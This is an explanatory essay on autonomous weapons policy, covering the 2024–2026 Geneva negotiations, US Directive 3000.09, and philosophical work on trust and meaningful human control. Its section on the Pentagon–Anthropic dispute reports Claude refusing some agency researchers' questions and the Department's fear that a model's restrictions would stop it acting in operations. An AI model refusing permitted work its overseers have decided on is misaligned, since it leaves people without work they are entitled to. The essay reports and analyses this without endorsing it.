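Turkey would accept much of the wording provided that it has no new legal effect. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed shortly before the group was due to adopt its report, Turkey said it could join the consensus on certain understandings, including that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that its acceptance of sentences containing "must" did not mean that they reflected customary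 law.

Earlier in the session, Turkey had also objected to an unqualified requirement of predictability. It said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or for any complex system, including one that people operate. The objection is sound, and opponents of new rules are not the only ones who make it. France, which welcomed all four terms, also asked for the word "adequately".

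Turkey's approach may help states agree on a text, but they could then disagree about what it requires. One government could treat a sentence on control as a duty and another as a description of good practice. The United States cited this kind of disagreement as its reason for opposing the phrase on control.

All five states rely to some extent on current IHL. Ireland's delegate answered that IHL "is a floor, not a ceiling" and that the convention exists partly to develop it. He pointed out that the amended mines protocol contains engineering specifications that the general law does not clearly prescribe. If he is right, opponents cannot reject a duty to understand a weapon merely because current law contains none. They also have to show that the duty would do no good, or that states can achieve the same result by other means.

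### How Directive 3000.09 builds confidence

The best-known of these other means is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Commanders can exercise this judgement by deciding whether, where and when to use a weapon, so a person does not have to approve each strike or steer the weapon.

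In a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States told the Geneva group that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and the operation, and may differ between functions of the same weapon. For example, a ship's crew may have no time to assess each incoming missile but plenty of time to decide when to switch the defensive gun to automatic.

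The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the whole weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. For a radar-hunting munition, this would mean trials with decoys, jamming and radars that switch off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. If engineers change the system, testers must examine it again.

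The Department then has to pass this knowledge to the people who use the weapon. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show them the state of the system and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training and doctrine must cover what the weapon can and cannot do. The US delegate in Geneva also emphasised the role of people, describing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as "fundamentally a challenge for personnel".

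Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Several categories are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's content has much in common with what campaigners ask for. Its rules on interfaces and training are meant to produce something like functional understanding, and its rule on time and area restricts what the weapon can do. It leaves the circumstances of each attack to the commander, who must apply the law of war to them.

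The directive's main weakness as an alternative to a treaty is that the government that wants the weapons also decides whether they are good enough. That government can change the standard, and foreign governments have few ways to check how it applies the standard. A separate difficulty is that the procedure depends on how well tests represent battle.

### What changed in US policy in 2026

It is not publicly established whether the January 2023 text of the directive is still in force in late 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more quickly, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). A presidential memorandum issued that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish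 version of a Bloomberg story.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg story, describes the doctrine's new chapter on the future. The chapter says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisages systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

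A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This goes further than the 2023 directive, which has no general requirement for a human in the loop. The Navy's existing missile-defence guns do not contradict the statement, because they mostly work without AI. However, the official described only present practice and did not address what may come next, which is the doctrine's concern.

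In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons needed updating. These definitions determine which weapons go through senior review. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set deadlines for the command.

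None of these measures is known to have relaxed the directive's rules on testing, interfaces or review, but they make it harder to present the directive as a settled substitute for international rules. The president has ordered a revision, and the newest public edition of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018. These conditions make it easier to defend Pakistan's complaint that other states cannot verify national measures.

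### Whether commanders will refuse weapons they cannot trust

A commander has his own reasons to refuse a weapon he cannot trust. If a munition misses an enemy radar, he may lose the aircraft he sends through the valley behind it. If it attacks his own transmitter, he may lose his crew. Even a harmless failure wastes a munition and may alert the enemy. He will therefore ask for evidence that the weapon works, or decline to use it, whether or not a treaty requires him to. This is a serious argument because a cautious user can act on these concerns every day, while treaty negotiations may take years.

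The main objection is that a commander's interest in winning gives him much more reason to prevent some failures than others. In an invented example, one munition destroys the enemy radar in 90 launches out of 100 and hits a civilian transmitter in 5, while a second destroys the radar in 75 and hits a civilian transmitter in 1. A commander who needs the radars destroyed by morning has a military reason to choose the first, although it hits civilian transmitters five times as often. His interest in winning does not push him towards the second, although discipline, public opinion and the fear of prosecution may.

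Pressure can also lead a commander to use a weapon he doubts. The new US doctrine gives the speed of war and the advances of adversaries as reasons the armed forces may have to adopt full autonomy. A force in that position would rely on its weapons because it feared the alternatives, so its use of them would be poor evidence that it understood them. The directive's waiver for urgent military need applies in such situations. Commanders' self-interest therefore helps guard against weapons that do not work, but it offers little protection against weapons that work for their users and endanger other people.

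### Whether autonomy makes effects match intent

In the same 2018 paper, the United States argued that autonomy can help people do what they intend. An operator may control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if he presses the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Another may lose control of a homing munition as soon as he launches it, yet get much closer to the result he wanted than he would with an unguided weapon. Roff and Moyes conclude from a similar example that the operator needs more information and control, while the United States concludes that manual control is the wrong measure.

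The argument is strong against inaccurate weapons. If a gun crew must fire 40 unguided shells to be fairly sure of destroying an enemy radar near a farmhouse, and each shell has an independent 1% chance of hitting the farmhouse, the chance that at least one hits it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. These figures are invented, as are the others in the table.

| Means of attack | Hits the farmhouse | Strikes a civilian radar elsewhere | Either |
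|---|---|---|---|
| 40 unguided shells | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Munition that selects its own target | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Guided munition aimed at a target chosen by a person | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The autonomous munition is far safer than the shells, even though it sometimes picks the wrong radar. Someone comparing only these two would have a humanitarian reason to prefer it. The main objection, based on the third row, is that most of the improvement comes from guidance, which an army can have while a person still selects the target. In this example, letting the machine select the target makes the attack more dangerous than having a person do it.

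Different figures would reverse the order of the last two rows. A tired operator watching a poor video image might choose the wrong target more often than the seeker does, and if the enemy jams the radio link, the operator cannot choose a target during the flight. Turkey asked that measures against bias not discourage AI models that can withstand jamming. Autonomy in selecting targets may therefore improve precision in some operations, but the claim needs evidence for each kind of weapon and setting.

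The commander also still has to know something about the autonomous munition's errors and about the valley to say that the munition is the more careful choice. The 4% in the table would be zero if there were no civilian radar within range.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a legal dispute arose in the United States over who decides whether a system is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Like the US position in Geneva, the Department's demand would let the law alone set the limits.

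According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. It opposed domestic surveillance for a different reason, saying that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. The word "yet" implies that better models could in principle overcome the first objection.

The Department objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. After the appeals court's ruling in September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development,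 which is much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic names.

When the negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates the decision to 3 March and summarises the Department's evidence, which was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

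Anthropic feared that a model in an autonomous weapon would act when it should not, while the Department feared that restrictions trained into the model by its maker would stop it from acting when it should. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority of the appeals court, found it reasonable to worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. A weapon's user has reason to fear both failures, but the court had to decide only whether the Department's fear justified excluding a supplier, so its ruling does not show that current models are reliable enough to select targets.

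The evidence about Claude's refusals also has limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

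The dispute gives mixed support to the argument from commanders' interest. The Department acted against a system that it feared would fail its forces. Yet Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Department used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Nothing in the report suggests that Claude controlled an autonomous weapon, but it does show that an armed force may keep relying on a system while its leaders call the supplier a risk.

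On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation made under one of the two laws and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one, so the Department may still exclude Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Michael said in November that the Department was not using Claude for "war activities".

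On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

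## The view that reliability is not enough for trust

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough. Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that reliability alone would not be enough, at least for weapons that adapt and plan during a battle. They think soldiers would need to trust such weapons roughly as they trust one another, and that armed forces currently give them no way to do so.

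### The argument of Roff and Danks

Roff and Danks start from "thin" trust, which depends only on how predictable and reliable a thing is. In undated slides titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they say that soldiers need only this kind of trust in their equipment. A soldier can trust a rifle if he knows what it will do when he pulls the trigger. If it jams, the cause is mechanical, so he doesn't have to consider motives. But thin trust extends only to familiar conditions, because a rifle's record in the desert may not show how it will work in the Arctic.

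They then claim that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. They have in mind machines that recognise changes in their surroundings and plan beyond the immediate goal, and they expect such machines in the near future. In an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gave the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance how it will move or whom it will classify as hostile. The paradoxical conclusion in the slides is that more autonomy leads to less trust.

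Soldiers also face situations that no training covered, and they cope through what Roff and Danks call "thick" trust in one another. A soldier may never have practised fighting near a burning market, but he can expect a comrade to hold her fire when children run out, because he knows what matters to her. He would need similar knowledge of an autonomous weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions to trust it in the same situation.

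Their last premise is that armed forces buy weapons, train soldiers and deploy both in ways that prevent this deeper trust from forming. In the slides, they propose three remedies and suggest that armies may need all of them: a specialist handler, like those who work with military dogs; training with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions; and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses. Roff and Danks are therefore setting conditions for using these weapons, and their argument doesn't by itself support a ban.

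### Which premises are doubtful

The claim that autonomous weapons are unpredictable is partly a matter of definition. Danks told Increment that the important feature of these systems is that the person deploying them cannot entirely know or predict how they will function. If autonomous weapons are defined this way, it remains open how many real weapons qualify. The Harpy selects its own target, so it is autonomous in the sense that states use, but it makes no plans. Its crew may need only thin trust in how it responds to a signal.

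In Danks's example, whom the robot classifies as hostile matters far more than its path through the room, especially if someone surrenders. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. Predictability is not a simple measure either, since a weapon may be predictable enough for one task and place but not for another. The argument that reliability is not enough is strongest for weapons that must classify people or objects in places the user cannot close off.

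A different problem with the idea of deeper trust is that there may be nothing in the machine for such trust to be about, because autonomous weapons, as Roff and Danks concede in their slides, do not have human beliefs, desires or reasons. In the interview, Danks describes the more modest idea of knowing what the system prioritises and which actions it has available. Suppose a planning program adds 10 points for each enemy vehicle destroyed and deducts 100 for each civilian it detects nearby. A soldier who knows this can work out that it will hold fire near a crowd it has detected, even in a town it has never entered, and that it will fire if its sensors miss the crowd. This knowledge is useful, but it is close to functional understanding and has little to do with friendship or loyalty.

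Knowing the priorities also helps less with machines than with people. A comrade's decency is useful in a new situation partly because she notices that the situation is new. Danks says engineers are good at building systems that work in particular contexts, but not necessarily ones that detect a change of context. An enemy can exploit this. Pieces of tape on a stop sign have caused self-driving cars' perception systems to misclassify it as a speed limit sign, and Danks expects opponents to look hard for similar tricks against weapons.

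The premise about training and procurement depends on what armies do, which can change. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, notes that the 2023 version of the US directive already calls for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, without setting out how they are to get it. He proposes developing the handler idea into a full method. Handlers would be present while engineers train the system, try to trick or break it themselves, decide in the field when it is safe to "take off the leash", and take part in repairs and retraining.

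Unlike Roff and Danks, Wood thinks trust depends more on familiarity than on insight into why a system acts. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour, and people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. He also borrows a distinction from the psychologists Malle and Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. The two can conflict, because a weapon that often holds fire when civilians are near will strike less reliably than one that ignores them, but may deserve more moral trust.

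Familiarity is a good basis for trust in places like those where the handler has already watched the machine. It is a weaker answer to Roff and Danks, who are concerned with new situations, where Wood accepts that even a familiar system may surprise its handler. Wood also acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in some respects. A fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once, and an enemy may have poisoned the training data. A handler's feel for one machine would give little warning of either. Too much attachment to a machine is also dangerous. Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

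### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would reject the idea of trusting a weapon. *Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting someone seems to mean relying on their good will towards us, "as distinct from their dependable habits". A prisoner may rely on a guard to lock the door at ten every night, but he doesn't trust the guard in Baier's sense. Other accounts distinguish trust from reliance differently. For Russell Hardin, trusting someone requires believing that their interests include one's own. Nickel and Vaesen distinguish predicting that someone will do something from judging that they ought to do it.

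A munition has no good will, no interest in its crew and no obligations, so on any account of trust that requires one of these, the crew can rely on it but not trust it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some writers therefore call talk of trust in artefacts a category mistake. According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), a robot can disappoint people if it malfunctions or if they overestimated it, but people who disregard its intentions and understanding are treating it as a reliable tool.

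The distinction between reliance and trust matters for responsibility. If a munition hits a civilian airfield and the crew complain that it betrayed their trust, they are talking as if the munition had wronged someone. Only the people who built, tested or launched it can have done that. Wood holds that machines never act and "only ever execute processes", and that handlers are responsible for the results. He also wants handlers to view their systems as collaborators, though, whether or not the systems are agents. He hopes this will make handlers more careful, but it could also lead them to blame the system, as the crew do.

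Roff and Danks can accept most of this. They already deny that autonomous weapons are moral agents, although they also deny that the weapons are mere tools. By contrast, *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, describes trust in these weapons as a binary decision. Someone who sees a weapon as a tool can be content with predictability and reliability, while someone who sees it as a moral agent will demand more.

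But replacing "trust" with "reliance" doesn't solve the problem of new situations. A crew that only relies on a munition still needs a reason to expect it to work in a new valley, and its record in other valleys may not provide one. If the crew can sensibly rely on the weapon but not trust it, and the evidence for relying on it covers only the tested conditions, then it seems the crew should not use it in other conditions. That is stricter than the proposal of Roff and Danks, who hope to extend trust to new conditions by helping soldiers understand the weapon better.

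### Trust as a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) give an account of trust in machines that doesn't require the machine to have good will. They claim that all trust between people and AI is contractual. To trust a system is to believe that it will behave as a "contract" specifies, and any discussion of that trust has to make the contract explicit. On this account, a crew trusts a munition only to do certain things in certain conditions.

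*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the idea into a calculation. An assessor takes a system *f*, a contract *C* and the available evidence *E* about how the system behaves, and estimates

P(*f* fulfils *C*, given *E*).

The paper argues that people can get the evidence they need by interacting with the system, even if they can't interpret its inner workings. This contradicts Roff and Danks, who want soldiers to know why a weapon does what it does.

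To use invented figures, a crew might estimate a 99.9% chance that a munition will stay inside its assigned area, a 99% chance that it will attack only listed signals, and an 80% chance that it will abort if the radar falls silent. The crew could rely on the first two behaviours and plan as if the munition could not abort. With only a single overall score for trustworthiness, the crew could not tell which behaviours to rely on.

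In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) applies contracts to autonomous weapons. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", people with the authority to do so would decide beforehand what a weapon may do, with expert advice and no time pressure. They would prepare by working with the system in exercises and simulations. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a very fast weapon and speed up that of a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people could follow the system's decisions. After an incident, lawyers could compare what happened with the directive's terms.

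The medical comparison is imperfect. Patients sign directives about their own bodies, and doctors interpret them when something unexpected happens. An advance control directive would mainly affect people who never agreed to it, and the machine could not ask the people who wrote it what they meant. Devitt also says that contracts imply an obligation on both the AI and its developer, but a machine cannot have an obligation to perform, and only the developer can be held responsible for a breach.

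*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a more basic objection. Believing in a contract does not make trust appropriate, because the user's beliefs may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the system is. A crew may be sure that its munition will ignore civilian radars because the manual says so, even though nobody has tested it.

Contracts also run into the problem of new situations. A precise term, such as "attack only signals on this list", is fairly easy to test but could permit an attack on a civilian airfield that has bought an old military radar. A general term, such as "attack only military objectives", would rule out that attack, but no set of trials can show that the munition will keep to it everywhere. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be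 predictable enough to satisfy legal and ethical concerns. A contract is therefore most useful as a record of what the user is counting on and who promised it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a broader proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*. They consider human control too limiting, because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They prefer to build on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to decide how to proceed. But mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. If Roff and Danks are right, armies cannot assume the mutual trust it requires and would have to build it first.

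### Trust in the people who tested the weapon

Soldiers depend on much equipment that they don't understand. A paratrooper may be unable to explain why his parachute opens, but he trusts the people who made, packed and inspected it. These people can have good will towards him, and they can betray him by signing off a parachute they never checked. This trust satisfies Baier's definition and puts responsibility on people who can bear it.

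Several proposals would extend such trust to autonomous weapons. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues want testers to assess whether a system shows its goals, its awareness of context and the limits of its task, so that designers, testers and users share an understanding of it. They also want scenario-based training. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, presents meaningful human certification as an alternative to meaningful human control. Oversight seems to matter to soldiers too, since Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, lists it among the foundations of service members' trust in AI.

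This is the most convincing of the three replies for equipment that soldiers use under the conditions in which it was tested. It also explains why an ordinary soldier doesn't need to study a neural network. But testers can vouch only for what they have examined. They may know how often a munition confused two signals on the test range without knowing which signals will be present where it is used. Danks thinks developers should ask how to tell users which contexts a system will work in and which it probably won't. Without that information, a certificate may make a commander more confident in a system under conditions where nobody has reason to trust it.

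The user also keeps some responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a pilot who depends on the expertise and good will of engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Before take-off, he still has to check, or have others check, whether the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and a system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, the fault is partly his. Responsibility may pass to the designer if the pilot checked properly but the designer misunderstood the system.

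### The two conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven

McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers often speak of trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers speak of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, try to say what control requires when a machine acts without direct supervision. Their account explains what a reliable weapon may lack without requiring soldiers to form a personal bond with it.

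The argument starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that he should help an injured person in the street but be unable to make himself go out, so he does not meet the first condition. People can meet the second condition through an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

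Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these ideas to systems made up of people and machines:

- *Tracking*: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which they depend.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

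A weapon can have an excellent test record and still fail the tracking condition. In a hypothetical case, engineers train a radar-hunting munition's neural network to distinguish military radars from civilian ones. They record the military radars in open desert and the civilian ones near cities, where buildings reflect the signals, so the network learns to treat any signal without echoes as military. In trials with the same kinds of signal, the munition attacks the military radars in 98 of 100 runs and never attacks a civilian one. An army then launches it over open country that contains a civilian airfield, and it attacks the airfield's radar.

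The munition did not distinguish military radars from civilian ones, which was the difference that mattered to its users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a similar case, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They use a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For the munition, the test is whether it would still have attacked if the radar had been civilian. In open country it would have, so it lacked the right connection to its users' reasons even when it hit military targets.

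Suppose the engineers find the fault and retrain the network. The munition now responds to the right features, but it still cannot recognise one old type of civilian radar. The engineers know this but assume that officers will take responsibility for deciding where to use the munition. The officer in charge knows he will have to answer for the attack, but after a short course he believes that the munition recognises every civilian radar. There happens to be no old radar in the valley, and the munition destroys the right target. The weapon worked, but it failed the tracing condition because nobody both understood its limits and accepted responsibility for its effects.

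A defender of reliability could answer, largely correctly, that the first failure only shows that the tests were too narrow. Trials in open country with civilian signals would have exposed the problem, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need only track the relevant facts well enough for its purpose. Tracking is close to reliability across all the conditions that matter, including ones nobody has met yet. But reliability cannot satisfy the tracing condition, which concerns what people know and whether they accept responsibility.

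The tracing condition is also weaker than what the ICRC asks of users. One well-informed engineer who accepted responsibility could satisfy it, even if the officer who launched the munition knew almost nothing. The paper's practical advice and the duty to check do call for commanders to have a sound understanding of their weapons, but the definition itself doesn't. The two conditions also don't guarantee lawful use. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both, and would then clearly be guilty.

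The conditions also leave open whose reasons the system should track and how well. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, has since tried to make the framework easier for designers to apply. The original proposal includes the suggestion of changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control on a road without cyclists. Similarly, limits on where a weapon is used and what types of target it may attack can make up for its weaknesses.

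### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a highly autonomous weapon could in principle remain under human control. Others, including the Holy See, think it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, no matter how advanced the machine is or how well people understand it. Many who hold this view appeal to human dignity. In the foreword to Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues (2018), *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Giorgio Franceschini of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, asks that the debate focus on the "inviolable nature of human dignity".

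If this objection is sound, even perfect knowledge of the weapon does not answer it. Even if a weapon killed only lawful targets and its crew foresaw this, a machine would still determine which people match the profile and kill them, without any person considering them at that moment. The objection has much less force against a munition that destroys an unmanned radar. It therefore supports a separate ban on targeting people, like the one the ICRC wants, better than it supports a general rule about what users must know.

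The main reply is that a user who foresees the effects has already made the decision. If an officer sends a weapon to a gate knowing that it will kill the two sentries there, he has decided to kill them, and the machine carries out his decision. Wood's claim that machines only execute processes supports this reply. So does the legal scholar Roorda's argument, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control even if nobody takes part in the final stage of the attack.

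This reply is convincing for the sentries but less so for a weapon that searches a district all day for armed men. In that case, the officer has decided that people of a certain description may die, and the machine applies the description to each person it detects. Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a person must decide shortly before each attack. In a passage that Devitt quotes, he also requires that this person have time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and be accountable. The officer may meet some of these requirements in the morning, but he cannot deliberate then about a man whom the weapon will first detect in the afternoon.

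Defenders of the reply can point out that gunners also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Critics can answer that a shell doesn't sort people into those who will die and those who won't. These critics can accept that the officer made the decision and bears full responsibility, and still hold that the machine's sorting wronged the person it selected. Better evidence about the weapon cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides may already agree on everything the weapon will do.

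The reply is also available only to users who foresee the effects. Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, writes that before deploying such a weapon a general would have to consider, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether the staff could deactivate it at once and how well its operators are trained. An officer who launches the weapon without considering such things can hardly claim to have decided whom it would kill.

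## What a rule should require users to know

A rule that required officers to consider a weapon's limits before launching it would have to specify what they must know and how sure they must be. Much of the argument about this in Geneva concerned one clause, under which autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Chair of the talks took the clause out of his draft in 2025 and put it back in 2026. He then removed the word "explainable" a day before the group was due to adopt its report.

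### How the clause changed

The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised his text many times between 2024 and 2026. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025 in its archive of the talks. The text still included the four terms in that period, but the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 omits them. It recommends instead that states test their weapons and train the people who use them, so that people understand what the weapons can do and what effects to expect.

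Campaigners and other observers could respond to the changes at an online consultation on 28 January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, found "cautious optimism and remaining concerns" there. At the March session, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged states to keep everything in the draft that helped ensure meaningful human control, including users' functional understanding. The four terms were back by 7 July, when the Chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. At the September session, Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return, according to the United Nations transcript.

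| Date | Text | Properties named |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to May 2025 | Rolling text | All four |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None of the four |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report, paragraph 39(c) | All four, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" |
| August 2026 | Chair's suggestions, paragraph 40(c) | All four, without "adequately"; effects as well as operation to be predictable |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report, paragraph 39(c) | Reliable ("adequately"), predictable and traceable |

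The Chair said he dropped "adequately" in August because delegations had complained about ambiguous terms. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 3 September, he told the group that he had tried to bridge its differences by clarifying what the concepts required. "Adequately" returned, but only before "reliable". "Predictable" moved later in the sentence, without a qualifier.

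That afternoon, the United States preferred to delete the clause but was willing to work on it, and Israel supported deletion. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep at least "predictable" and "traceable". Pakistan, Austria and Peru also regretted the loss of "explainable", and Peru warned that it would ask for the word back if others reopened the clause to delete more of it. Ukraine supported the whole draft, which still contained the clause, and promised not to insist on amendments beyond minor edits. With six more speakers waiting, the Chair put the clause aside for informal talks, according to the United Nations transcript.

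The next evening, he proposed stopping the clock and moved the delegates to another room to finish the report. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 states on 5 September, before the text was public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The transcripts, which are machine-made and unofficial, do not show whether the adopted report kept the clause or, if it did, how the clause is worded. The last version that delegates discussed in open session was dated 3 September, and they mostly paraphrased it.

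### The ban on unforeseeable effects

The December draft dropped the four terms but kept a stronger provision. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances ...". The comma favours the ICRC's reading, in which existing law sets the standard for both anticipating and limiting effects. The phrase "in the circumstances of their use" ties the test to a particular attack.

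The ban does not specify who must be able to anticipate the effects. Suppose a seeker has a fault that only its engineers know about. They can foresee that the munition will attack a civilian airfield's radar, but the crew cannot. The ban forbids the crew to use the munition if "cannot be anticipated" means that the people launching it cannot anticipate its effects, but not if it means that nobody can.

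Another provision in the same draft is clearer about whose knowledge counts. It recommends that states ensure the weapons' effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". Under that wording, the engineers' knowledge would not be enough unless they passed it on. But the provision is only a recommendation, and "adequately" makes it easier to satisfy than the ban.

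By September 2026, the ban was paragraph 32 of the draft report, and the delegates spent more time discussing its verb than its content. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used" and called the change stylistic, and India sympathised. Norway agreed that the two phrases mean nearly the same, but wanted the word "prohibited" because many states hope for an instrument that prohibits some weapons and regulates others. Switzerland pointed out that the convention's preamble speaks of prohibiting weapons.

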